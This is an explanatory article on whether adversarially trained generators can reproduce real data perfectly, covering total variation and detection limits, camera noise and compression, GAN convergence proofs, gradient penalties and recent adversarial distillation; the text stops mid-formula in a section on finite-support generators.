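# Can a generator trained against a discriminator reproduce real data perfectly? Theory, experiments, and the part played by camera noise and compression

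## What a perfect reproduction of real data would mean

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data, such as images, sound or text, resembling a collection of examples. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed building one from two neural networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator takes a real or generated sample and outputs the probability that it is real. The discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator gets wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to police and counterfeiters, and proved that under ideal conditions the contest has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the source of the data exactly.

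A detector, like a discriminator, is trained to tell generated data from real data, but researchers train it on the output of a finished generator and never use its results to train that generator. A generator may therefore produce output that its own discriminator can't distinguish from real data but a later detector can.

A perfect generator would have the same distribution as the real data, meaning that it would produce each possible item with the same probability as the real source. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting AI-written text, describes two lotteries over all possible essays, one human and one machine, in which every essay has some chance (possibly zero) of being drawn. The same description applies to photographs. Nobody can write down the odds in either lottery, and an observer sees only the items drawn. A perfect generator's images would be different pictures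 from the real photographs, but the two sets would show no statistical difference beyond chance, just like two sets of real photographs from the same source.

### Copying records and matching their source

Reproducing real data could also mean outputting the training images again, which is much easier. Each output would be a real photograph, so a judge who had never seen the training set could not tell a single output from a new photograph. Yet the copier's distribution is almost as far from the real one as possible. It puts all its probability on, say, 50,000 images, and a camera will practically never produce any of those exact files again. Anyone with the training set could therefore tell the copier's output from new photographs almost without error. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) states the actual aim of generative modelling as drawing from an unknown distribution given only a finite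 number of examples.

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step and need no discriminator, can both copy training images and produce new, coherent ones. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites several studies in which they made near-exact copies. An experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows the two behaviours appearing at different stages of training. It used two diffusion models, each trained on its own set of 2,048 celebrity faces, with no face in common. For a while the two models generated nearly identical images. With further training, each model's images diverged from the other's and came to resemble its own training set. The early agreement is good evidence that neither model was copying at that stage, but weaker evidence that they had found the true distribution of faces, since two networks of the same design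 can share the same mistakes.

The usual check for copying compares each generated item with its nearest neighbour in the training set. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), which concerns simulated fluid flow, describes a version based on cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two samples are the same up to overall scale. A cluster of scores near 1 indicates copying. If the model generalises, the scores resemble those between each training sample and its own nearest neighbour in the training set. Passing this check does not establish that the generated data match the real data. *Beyond Sample Copying* reports that state-of-the-art diffusion models remove noise more accurately from training images than from unseen ones, whether or not any output is a verbatim copy. The gap widens with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets.

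### Total variation and the best possible accuracy

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. Take any yes-or-no property of an item, such as "the left half is brighter than the right", and compare the probability that a real item has it with the probability that a generated item has it. TV is the largest gap that any property can give. For a real distribution P and a generated one Q over a countable set of possible items, it also equals half the summed differences:

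TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A TV of 0 means that the distributions are identical. A TV of 1 means that no item can come from both.

Schnell derives the link between TV and detection for text. Suppose that real and generated items are equally common and that a judge knows both distributions perfectly. The judge does best by attributing each item x to the source more likely to produce it. The judge then errs only when x came from the less likely source, which contributes ½ min{P(x), Q(x)} to the average error. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, and each distribution sums to 1, so the minima add up to 1 − TV. The lowest possible error is therefore (1 − TV)/2, and the highest possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) uses the same formula for images and defines the perceptual quality of an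 image-restoration program by how close it brings the best judge to 50% accuracy.

For example, someone has a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. They pick one at random, toss it once and report the result.

| Outcome | Fair coin | Biased coin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The differences sum to 0.6, so TV is 0.3 and the highest possible accuracy is 65%. A judge reaches it by saying "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails. This rule is right 80% of the time when the coin is biased and 50% of the time when it is fair, which averages to 65%. No judge can do better, because a single flip doesn't give enough information.

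TV also limits how many fakes a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that the share of fakes a detector flags can exceed the share of real items it flags by at most TV. At a TV of 0.3, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of real items catches at most 35% of the fakes. Accuracy figures can mislead when real and fake items are not equally common. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that against a perfect generator, no detector is more accurate than always guessing the more common class. If nine images in ten are real, always guessing "real" is 90% accurate but catches no fakes.

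The 65% ceiling applies to a single toss. With two tosses the best accuracy is 69.5%, and with ten it is about 85%, reached by calling the coin biased at seven or more heads. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows more generally that for independent samples from two sources that differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. A photograph has millions of pixel values, so it is more like a long run of tosses than a single one. The pixels are not independent, so the result does not carry over directly, but a bias too slight to notice in any single pixel can still identify the whole image as generated if it recurs across enough of them.

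### Indistinguishable to whom

TV covers every possible test, including tests that nobody has invented. Most claims that generated data "cannot be told from real data" rest on a weaker standard. The data may be indistinguishable to people, who look at an image for seconds or minutes, or to a given class of detectors, such as all networks of a certain size trained on a certain number of examples. The strictest standard is that no possible test can distinguish the data, which requires a TV of 0.

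Data that meet the strictest standard also meet the other two. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints* (2025), a work of compression theory, defines near-perfect realism by a very small total variation distance because any judge can then do little better than guess. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses a related requirement, that data satisfy every critic a computer could run, where a critic is a procedure that scores how untypical an item is. Data that satisfy all these critics also satisfy any weaker judge, including a human observer. The proof combines the critics into one universal critic, which no computer can run, so the standard is useful for reasoning but nobody can apply it in an experiment.

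The converse is not guaranteed. In *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, for example, Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026) built a program that adds synthetic camera noise to clean phone photographs, then switched off the part that makes neighbouring pixels vary together. The reduced version scored about 5% better than the full one on a measure that compares only how often each noise value occurs, but its error was nearly seven times as large on a measure that compares neighbouring pixels.

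Experiments can therefore refute a claim of perfect reproduction but cannot prove it. A detector that reaches 90% accuracy on equal numbers of real and generated images shows that TV is at least 0.8 (allowing for sampling error), since no detector's expected accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2. A detector with 50% accuracy puts no upper limit on TV, because a better detector may exist. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) makes a similar point about the critics in adversarial training, whose scores give only lower bounds on the distance between distributions.

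### From scene to file

Whether a reproduction is perfect also depends on which distribution it is meant to match. Theis calls an image realistic if it is a plausible draw from a stated distribution, so a scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a digit but not as a natural scene. "Real photographs" is not a definite target, because camera noise and compression alter a picture between the scene and the file.

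Light passes through the lens and lands on a grid of photodiodes, components that turn light into electrical charge, roughly one per pixel. Light arrives as photons, and the number each pixel collects varies randomly between exposures. This variation is called shot noise. The photodiodes also differ slightly in sensitivity, in a fixed pattern particular to each sensor. *Photo Response Non-Uniformity Extraction and Detection*, by Loison, Bammey and colleagues, describes this pattern as a fingerprint of the camera. A longer exposure collects more light, as *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains, whereas a higher ISO setting multiplies the signal the sensor has already recorded. According to Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, phones often need to multiply the signal a lot, which amplifies the noise too. They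 put a typical phone sensor at about 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for many professional cameras.

A chip in the camera then processes the raw reading. It subtracts the small positive value the sensor reports even in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where less light falls. Each photodiode sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so the chip has to estimate the other two colours from nearby pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore estimates. The chip then corrects the white balance, reduces noise and adjusts brightness and contrast. Finally, the camera rounds the values and encodes them in a format such as JPEG or HEIF, often storing colour at lower resolution than brightness and attaching metadata (*Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual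 Perception*, 2025). If the picture is shared, a website or messaging app may shrink it and compress it again.

Few of these steps are standard. Delbracio and colleagues note that many of the algorithms are proprietary, and that two makers using the same chip can tune it to give their photographs a different look. Owners of raw files can also process them in software such as Darktable or Lightroom, which *Learning Joint Denoising, Demosaicing, and Compression* (2025) counts as a further source of variation. The distribution of real photographs is therefore a mixture, P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …, where each component is the distribution for one combination of camera, settings, software and file history, and each weight w is that combination's share of all photographs. Schnell takes the same view of human writing, describing it as a family of distributions rather than a single one.

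When real data is a mixture, detection accuracy alone does not show what a generator gets wrong. If a generator matches nine tenths of the mixture perfectly but never produces the remaining tenth, which comes from an unmistakable type of camera, TV is 0.1. The best judge of single images then scores only 55%, although a whole category of photograph is missing. If a generator instead covers every scene and subject in the right proportions but saves its images in a way that no camera does, TV is 1, even though the difference has nothing to do with what the images show. If real and generated images later pass through the same compression, TV can fall or stay the same but cannot rise, because processing cannot create a difference that was absent from its input.

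### Noise has to be produced, not predicted

To reproduce shot noise perfectly, a generator only has to draw fresh noise with the right probabilities. It doesn't have to predict how many photons a pixel will collect, which nobody can do. Similarly, nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but anyone with a second fair coin can reproduce its distribution exactly.

Minimizing prediction error can even make a program's outputs easier to tell from real data. Blau and Michaeli consider a signal that is always −1, 0 or 1, which a program has to recover from a noisy reading. The program with the smallest average squared error outputs a weighted average of the three values, perhaps 0.4, which the true signal never equals. In images, the same averaging appears as blur. A program that instead picks one of the three values at random, in proportion to their probability given the reading, has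 twice the minimum average squared error. But it reproduces the signal's distribution exactly, so no test that uses only its outputs can tell them from real signals.

Producing the right randomness is still an engineering problem. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, observe that hairs, freckles and pores can be placed randomly without changing how a viewer perceives a portrait, "as long as they follow the correct distribution". Their generator starts from 512 random numbers, and its largest images have more than three million colour values. A conventional generator has to produce all its fine detail from its few random inputs, which uses up capacity and often leaves repeating patterns. Karras and colleagues therefore fed fresh random noise into every layer. They measured the result with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID),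 which compares the average and spread of a pretrained network's features for real and generated images. Lower values mean a closer match. FID fell from 4.88 to 4.42 on one set of faces, but only from 5.07 to 5.06 on another.

The noise program of Song and Rodríguez Muñoz draws independent random numbers, blends neighbouring ones until they vary together as measured noise does, and converts each into a noise value using a table indexed by the brightness of the clean image. They fitted it separately for each of 16 combinations of camera and ISO setting. To test it, they trained one network to remove real noise and another to remove synthetic noise, then ran both on real noisy photographs. The network trained on synthetic noise scored 0.72 decibels lower on a standard measure of accuracy, a smaller gap than for any other noise generator in the comparison. Part of the measured noise follows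 the edges of objects, which the program cannot reproduce because its table is indexed by brightness alone, though Song and Rodríguez Muñoz acknowledge that this part may be a flaw in the dataset. A richer model could in principle reproduce this pattern, which has nothing to do with the unpredictability of individual photons.

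## The 2014 training game, and a small version of it that never settles

The case for perfect reproduction begins with a proof about an idealised game. Goodfellow and colleagues tied both networks to a single score. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and the generator to lower it:

V = (average of log D(x) over real items) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated items)

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that item x is real, and the logarithms are natural. A discriminator that outputs 1 for every real item and 0 for every generated item scores 0, the maximum. One that always outputs ½ scores 2 log ½, about −1.386. The generator can affect only the second average, since it has no influence on the real data.

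### The best discriminator for a given generator

Suppose that the generator stays fixed for now. Real items have distribution P and generated items have distribution Q, so item x contributes P(x) log D(x) + Q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the score. If the discriminator can be any function at all, its output for one item places no limit on its output for another, and each contribution can reach its maximum separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best output:

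D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

For example, take the two coins from the previous section, and suppose the fair coin is the real source and the coin that lands heads 80% of the time is the generator.

| Outcome | Real, P | Generated, Q | Best output, P/(P + Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.385 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 |

If we answer "real" when the output is above ½ and "generated" when it is below, we call tails real and heads generated. This is the same rule as before, so it has the same 65% accuracy.

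The next step is to put the best discriminator back into the score. Write M for the average of the two distributions, so that P + Q = 2M. Then D*(x) = P(x)/2M(x), and its logarithm is log(P(x)/M(x)) − log 2. The term for generated items splits in the same way. The two constants add up to −log 4, which leaves

V = −log 4 + 2 JSD(P, Q)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the mean of two averages, that of log(P(x)/M(x)) over real items and that of log(Q(x)/M(x)) over generated items. It is 0 only when P and Q are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.693) when no item can come from both. For the coins it is 0.051, so V is about −1.285. If the generator's coin became fair, the best discriminator would output ½ for both outcomes and V would fall to −1.386, its lowest possible value against the best discriminator.

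By the 2014 equilibrium theorem, the generator's score against the best possible discriminator is lowest only when the generator's distribution Q equals the data distribution P. According to *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a Princeton course on the theory of deep learning, replacing the logarithms with other scoring functions turns the same game into the minimisation of other distances, including total variation.

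### What the convergence proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training can reach the solution the theorem identifies. For any fixed discriminator, V changes in a straight line as the generated probabilities change. Choosing the best discriminator for every Q means taking the highest of these lines at each point, which gives a bowl with a single lowest point, at Q = P. Small enough steps downhill therefore lead there.

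The generator's steps have to be small, and the discriminator has to be optimal again before each one. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.385 for heads and 0.714 for tails, each head adds −0.486 to the generator's average and each tail adds −1.253. The generator would then minimize its score by always producing tails, which is further from a fair coin than where it started. If the generator moves only to 60% heads and the discriminator becomes optimal again, its outputs change to 0.455 and 0.556. The push towards tails is then weaker, and it disappears when the coin is fair.

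The proof therefore assumes that the generator can produce any distribution, and that the discriminator can be any function and reaches its optimum at every step. Reaching the optimum also requires exact knowledge of both distributions, because the formula for D* uses P(x) and Q(x) for every possible x. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the condition as updating both players "directly in function space", meaning that training can change the probabilities and outputs themselves. Real training instead changes a network's weights, and each weight affects the output for many items at once.

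Goodfellow and colleagues knew that their networks did not meet these conditions, because a neural network generator can represent only a limited family of distributions and training could stall at several settings of its weights. They used such networks anyway because they performed well in practice. Training the discriminator to its optimum at every step would also have taken too much computation and, on a finite dataset, led to overfitting, so in their experiments they updated the discriminator once per generator update.

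A finite dataset causes a further problem. If the networks had unlimited capacity but P were a training set of 50,000 photographs instead of the source behind them, the theorem would still hold, and its unique solution would be the copier described in the previous section. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) makes this point about adversarial training in general: a generator that can match its training sample exactly has merely overfitted. The game is useful only if something keeps the networks from solving it perfectly on the data they have.

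### When real and generated data barely overlap

The proof suggests training the discriminator as close to its optimum as possible before each change to the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, reported that this doesn't work because the updates to the generator get worse as the discriminator improves.

Their explanation is geometric. An image with three million colour values is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Natural images occupy a tiny part of that space, since almost any random choice of colour values looks like static. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a standard generator that turns 512 random numbers into an image can reach only a thin surface of at most 512 dimensions. Two thin surfaces in so large a space almost never line up, much like two curves drawn on a sheet of paper. The curves may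 cross at a few points, but those points have zero probability, so nearly every point on either curve belongs to that curve alone.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when the two distributions lie on such surfaces, a perfect discriminator exists, even if the surfaces are extremely close together. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at log 2 until the surfaces coincide, even as the generated images move closer to the real ones.

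A perfect discriminator also gives the generator nothing to learn from. Training adjusts the generator using the discriminator's slope, the rate at which the discriminator's output changes with small changes to the generated image. A perfect discriminator outputs 0 for a generated image and for every image close to it, so the slope is zero. Real discriminators are only nearly perfect. If ε measures how far one is from perfection, the update to the generator is at most Mε/(1 − ε), which goes to zero as ε does. Here M depends on how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights.

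Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on a DCGAN, an early adversarial image generator. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even after 25 passes, when the images looked remarkably good. In the best case, the updates the generator would have received shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. Because the frozen generator could not learn from the new discriminator, that discriminator was in effect a detector of differences that the original training had left.

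Goodfellow and colleagues had already encountered a mild form of the problem. Early in training, when generated images are obviously wrong, log(1 − D) barely changes, so they trained the generator to raise log D instead. This gives larger updates without changing the solution. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, the altered update reduces the divergence KL(Q‖P) but pushes the Jensen-Shannon divergence up. KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over generated items. It is very large when the generator makes images that the real source would never produce, but it hardly rises when the generator omits whole categories of real image. That may be why adversarial generators often produce convincing pictures with too little variety. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that if the discriminator's errors behave like independent random noise, the updates have infinite variance.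 They considered this assumption too strong, but in their experiments the updates grew larger and more erratic as the discriminator improved, and image quality fell when they applied them.

Their remedy was to add random noise to both the real and the generated images before the discriminator receives them. Noise spreads each thin surface into a cloud, and the clouds overlap. Suppose every real item is the number 0 and every generated item is 0.1. A discriminator can separate them perfectly, and TV is 1. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both lowers TV to 0.04 and the best possible accuracy to 52%. If the generated items were at 2 instead, the best accuracy with the same noise would be 84%. The discriminator's task therefore gets steadily harder as the generator approaches the right answer, so the discriminator's slope shows which way the generator should move. Arjovsky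 and Bottou proved that each update then pulls a generated image towards nearby real ones and away from places where generated images are too common.

The noise has to be added to both real and generated samples, and matching the noisy data is only a step towards matching the clean data. Arjovsky and Bottou bounded the remaining difference in Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The bound shrinks as the noise does, so they proposed reducing the noise gradually during training.

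### One number for each network

Overlap alone does not make the game settle. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives an example called the Dirac-GAN, in which each network has a single adjustable number. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, and a Dirac distribution puts all its probability on one point.

In the Dirac-GAN, every real item is the number 0 and every generated item is the number a. The discriminator gives item x the score b·x. A higher score means "more likely generated", the reverse of the 2014 convention. In the simplest version of the game, the discriminator is trained to raise the product ab and the generator is trained to lower it. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 0, where the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator gives every item the same score.

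The slope of ab is b in the direction of a, and a in the direction of b. If both players move at once with step size h, the updates are

a′ = a − hb

b′ = b + ha

Squaring the two lines and adding them gives a′² + b′² = (1 + h²)(a² + b²), because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step, which is 1% when h = 0.1. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the game runs as follows.

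| Step | Generator, a | Discriminator, b | Squared distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.37 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.60 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.87 |

At step 16 the generator is almost at the correct value, 0, but the discriminator's slope is near its steepest, so the next updates push the generator past 0. The slope takes about 16 more steps to flatten, and by then the generator is further from 0 than when it started. After 63 steps the pair has completed one cycle and begins a wider one.

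Smaller steps slow the growth without stopping it. At h = 0.01 the squared distance grows by 0.01% a step, and with infinitely small steps the pair would circle forever at a constant distance. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance grows for every step size, including when the score uses the logarithms of the 2014 game. If the players take turns instead of moving together, the path settles into a stable cycle at reasonable step sizes instead of spiralling outwards.

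A more powerful discriminator would not help here. Mescheder and colleagues showed that, in this example, straight-line discriminators are as powerful as the class of all functions, in the sense that the best of them recovers the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The updates cause the failure. When a is 0, real and generated items are identical, but the rule b′ = b + ha leaves b unchanged. If b is not 0, the discriminator still has a slope, which moves the generator away from a = 0.

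The same can happen with images. If real images lie on a thin surface, the score doesn't penalize the discriminator for sloping in directions that lead off that surface, even when the generator is already perfect. An earlier proof showed that training settles near the solution when both distributions spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues point out that data concentrated close to a thin surface still leave the game almost purely rotational, and training can then need impractically small steps. Photographs could therefore have this problem even though shot noise varies every pixel and may seem to satisfy the proof's condition.

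Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance does not stop the rotation either. The Wasserstein distance between the points 0 and a is the gap between them, so it falls smoothly as the generator approaches 0. But the best discriminator's slope must switch from one extreme to the other as a crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update does not generally reach the solution of the Dirac-GAN.

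### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

One change to the discriminator's objective does make the small game converge. A gradient penalty subtracts a multiple of the discriminator's average squared slope, so that a steep discriminator has to earn its steepness by separating the data. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is b everywhere. With a penalty of γb²/2, the discriminator's update becomes

b′ = b + h(a − γb)

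The generator's update stays the same. When the generator is right and a is 0, b now shrinks by a fraction hγ at each step instead of staying constant. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, the path spirals inwards, and the squared distance falls by an average of about 9% a step. After 63 steps the pair is about 0.04 from the solution, compared with 1.37 without the penalty. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears, and the game behaves like an ordinary minimisation problem.

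The penalty has to pull the slope towards zero. An earlier, widely used version pulls it towards 1, which keeps the discriminator sloped even at the solution. Mescheder and colleagues found that training the Dirac-GAN with this version does not converge.

For real networks, they defined two penalties on the discriminator's slope, R1 at real items and R2 at generated items. They proved that either one makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps. The proof also assumes that the generator can match the real data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small mismatch.

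In the simplest Dirac-GAN the updates are linear, so the penalty works from any starting point if the steps are small enough. For a deep network the result is only local, because the proof relies on a linear approximation that describes the updates well only close to the solution. Mescheder and colleagues showed that the approximate updates spiral inwards, but training starts from random weights, a long way from any solution. The penalty nevertheless worked well in their experiments. With R1 they trained generators on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Without it, the generators soon collapsed to a narrow range of images.

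Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, found a case where the difference between local and global convergence matters. They used a test set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image and counted how many kinds the generator learned to produce. They compared the classic score with a "relativistic" one, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's outputs for a generated item and a real item paired with it.

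| Score and penalty | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 |
| Classic, R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Training diverged |
| Classic, R1 only | Training diverged |

Both versions with R1 alone are proven to converge locally, but both failed early in training. At that stage generated images are far from real ones, so limiting the discriminator's slope at real images does little to limit it at generated images, where Huang and colleagues saw the slope explode. Adding R2 stabilised training with either score.

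Pairing explains the rest of the improvement. Under the classic score, the discriminator may separate all real items from all generated ones with one boundary, and the generator can lower its score by moving everything just past that boundary, into a few kinds of image. When the discriminator compares each generated item with a real one, it in effect has a boundary near every real item, so the generator no longer benefits from leaving out a kind of image. Earlier theory had shown that the relativistic score has no points of this type where training gets stuck, and Huang and colleagues proved that training with it converges locally when R1 or R2 is used.

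The circling is still a practical problem. Developers usually release a running average of a generator's weights from recent training, because the average makes better images than the latest version. In the Dirac-GAN, this average traces a smaller circle but still does not reach the centre. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) added a term that pulls the generator towards its own running average, and proved that the small game then converges, though again only locally. On face images, the change lowered the FID of one established generator from 3.90 to 3.15 but raised that of another slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27.

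### Games that have no equilibrium

All these convergence results assume that the generator can match the real data exactly. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If some setting of the generator matches the data, that generator forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that gives everything the same score. Real networks normally have no such setting, and Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the game may then have no equilibrium.

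In one of their examples, real items are random numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation above 1, say 2. The generator can shift and stretch a standard bell curve, but its standard deviation cannot exceed 1. The closest it can get, in Wasserstein distance, is a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Real items are then further from 0 on average, so the best discriminator scores each item by its distance from 0, and a high score means "real". Real items average about 1.6 and generated ones about 0.8. But if the discriminator stays as it is, the generator can raise its average score to about 3.0 by moving its centre to 3, even though its output is then a far worse match. Once the generator moves, the discriminator has to change too, and there is no pair of strategies at which neither player can gain by changing.

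Whether the Wasserstein game has an equilibrium depends on how the generator fails to match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that it does have one when the real curve is too narrow for the generator to match, rather than too wide.

They also looked for equilibria in working networks. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for up to 10,000 more updates. At an equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's score. In all six cases the score dropped quickly and the images deteriorated. The generators had made good images only while the discriminator was being trained too. The trained pairs were therefore not at an equilibrium, though one may have existed elsewhere.

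Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker notion of equilibrium, the "proximal equilibrium", that fits this behaviour better. It scores the generator after the discriminator has adjusted, with a penalty on the discriminator for moving far from its current position. They proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein game always has such an equilibrium. In the example above, shifting the centre to 3 no longer improves the generator's score once the discriminator can respond.

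Even when the perfect solution exists, training can drift away from it. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, studied a generator so simple that they could calculate its whole course of training when the data have very many dimensions. The generator has to find the few directions along which the real data mainly vary. If its built-in assumptions about the strength of that variation are wrong, particularly if they are too low, the correct directions can become unstable and training settles on a partly correct answer. Their proof covers only linear generators with one type of discriminator, so they regard this as a hypothesis about deeper networks.

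### Where adversarial training stands

Diffusion models and flow models now lead image generation. Both turn noise into an image gradually, and a flow model does so by following a learned path between the two. Both train against a fixed objective rather than a discriminator that changes during training. *The Minimax Principle II* names diffusion models and the transformers behind large language models as today's powerful generative frameworks, and describes adversarial training as more volatile. Diffusion and flow models are slower at generating images, because each image can take tens or hundreds of passes through the network, whereas an adversarial generator needs one.

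Adversarial training from scratch is still competitive on small images. Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2, a well-known generator of faces, of the many tricks that had kept it stable, and rebuilt it with their relativistic score, both gradient penalties and a more modern network. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, the resulting model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that took 200 passes through its network. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels it scored 2.09, against 2.23 for a strong diffusion model that took 79 passes. It covered slightly less of the variety in the real images than many diffusion models do. Its recall, which estimates the share of real images that lie within the generator's range, was 0.59, against about 0.63 for those models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images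 from text. It has since been used where data are scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, uses it to generate pictures of embryos.

Researchers now more often combine a discriminator with a diffusion or flow model. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a flow model with an adversarial objective to produce an image in a single pass. An ordinary adversarial generator can map any noise input to any image as long as the overall distribution is right, so its training has no definite target. Lin and colleagues encouraged a fixed pairing of noise and images, which made training much steadier. Their standard large model scored an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, and a version with 112 layers scored 1.94. Methods that aren't adversarial can also generate images in a single pass.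 *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 on the same test, better than most diffusion models that take up to 250 passes.

Discriminators have also become a common way to speed up finished diffusion models through distillation, in which a large, slow teacher model is used to train a faster student. According to *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), the adversarial score is usually secondary to objectives that make the student imitate the teacher, because purely adversarial training had been unstable at this scale and had produced images that did not follow the text prompt closely.

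ROAD, released in October 2026, drops the other objectives. The student begins as a copy of the diffusion model's weights, and after that, training no longer uses the teacher. The student learns to produce an image in one pass using only an adversarial score, computed on 500,000 real images with captions. A pretrained network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content, and the discriminator judges those numbers, rather than raw pixels, together with the words of the prompt. Li and colleagues limited how sharply the discriminator can respond to small changes, and extended the R1 penalty to each of its many outputs.

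Li and colleagues applied ROAD to two large text-to-image models and compared the results with real photographs, using 10,000 captions. The one-pass version of SDXL had an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for the original model. The one-pass version of SD3.5-M scored 13.73, against 18.01 for the original with 40 passes. A student can achieve a better FID than its teacher because it trains directly on real images. These figures slightly overstate ROAD's performance, since Li and colleagues chose the version of each student with the best FID. The SD3.5-M student also scored slightly below its teacher on all three measures designed to predict which images people prefer. Still, the results show that an adversarial score alone is enough for distillation at this scale, provided that a diffusion or flow model supplies the starting point.

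ROAD did not remove the difficulty of balancing the two networks. A larger encoder from the same family made the results worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to this difficulty. A random step mixes the encoder's numbers before the discriminator judges them, and in the usual design this mixing stays the same throughout training. Li and colleagues found that with fixed mixing, FID improved quickly but then fluctuated and slowly worsened over long training, even though the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a wide margin.

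Li and colleagues then replaced only the mixing with a new random one, and the discriminator's margin fell from about 5 to about 0. Simple classifiers trained on the newly mixed numbers could still tell real images from generated ones, and did so more easily than classifiers trained on numbers from the original mixing. The generator had corrected the errors that showed up strongly in the mixed numbers its discriminator received, and kept many of those that did not. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and the extended penalty then lowered it to 11.03.

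## Generators that satisfy their judge and still look wrong

The 2014 theorem assumes a discriminator that can be any function, but ROAD's discriminator, which missed many errors, was a network of fixed size. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a generator that can produce only a finite set of images can keep such a limited discriminator's accuracy close to chance. The number of images the generator needs grows only slightly faster than the discriminator's size.

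### How many images are enough

The generator in the proof holds m images drawn at random from the real source, and each time it outputs one of them, chosen at random. It works like the copier from the first section, except that its images need not come from the training set. The discriminator has p parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The stock is large enough if

m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · Lφ · p/ε) / ε²

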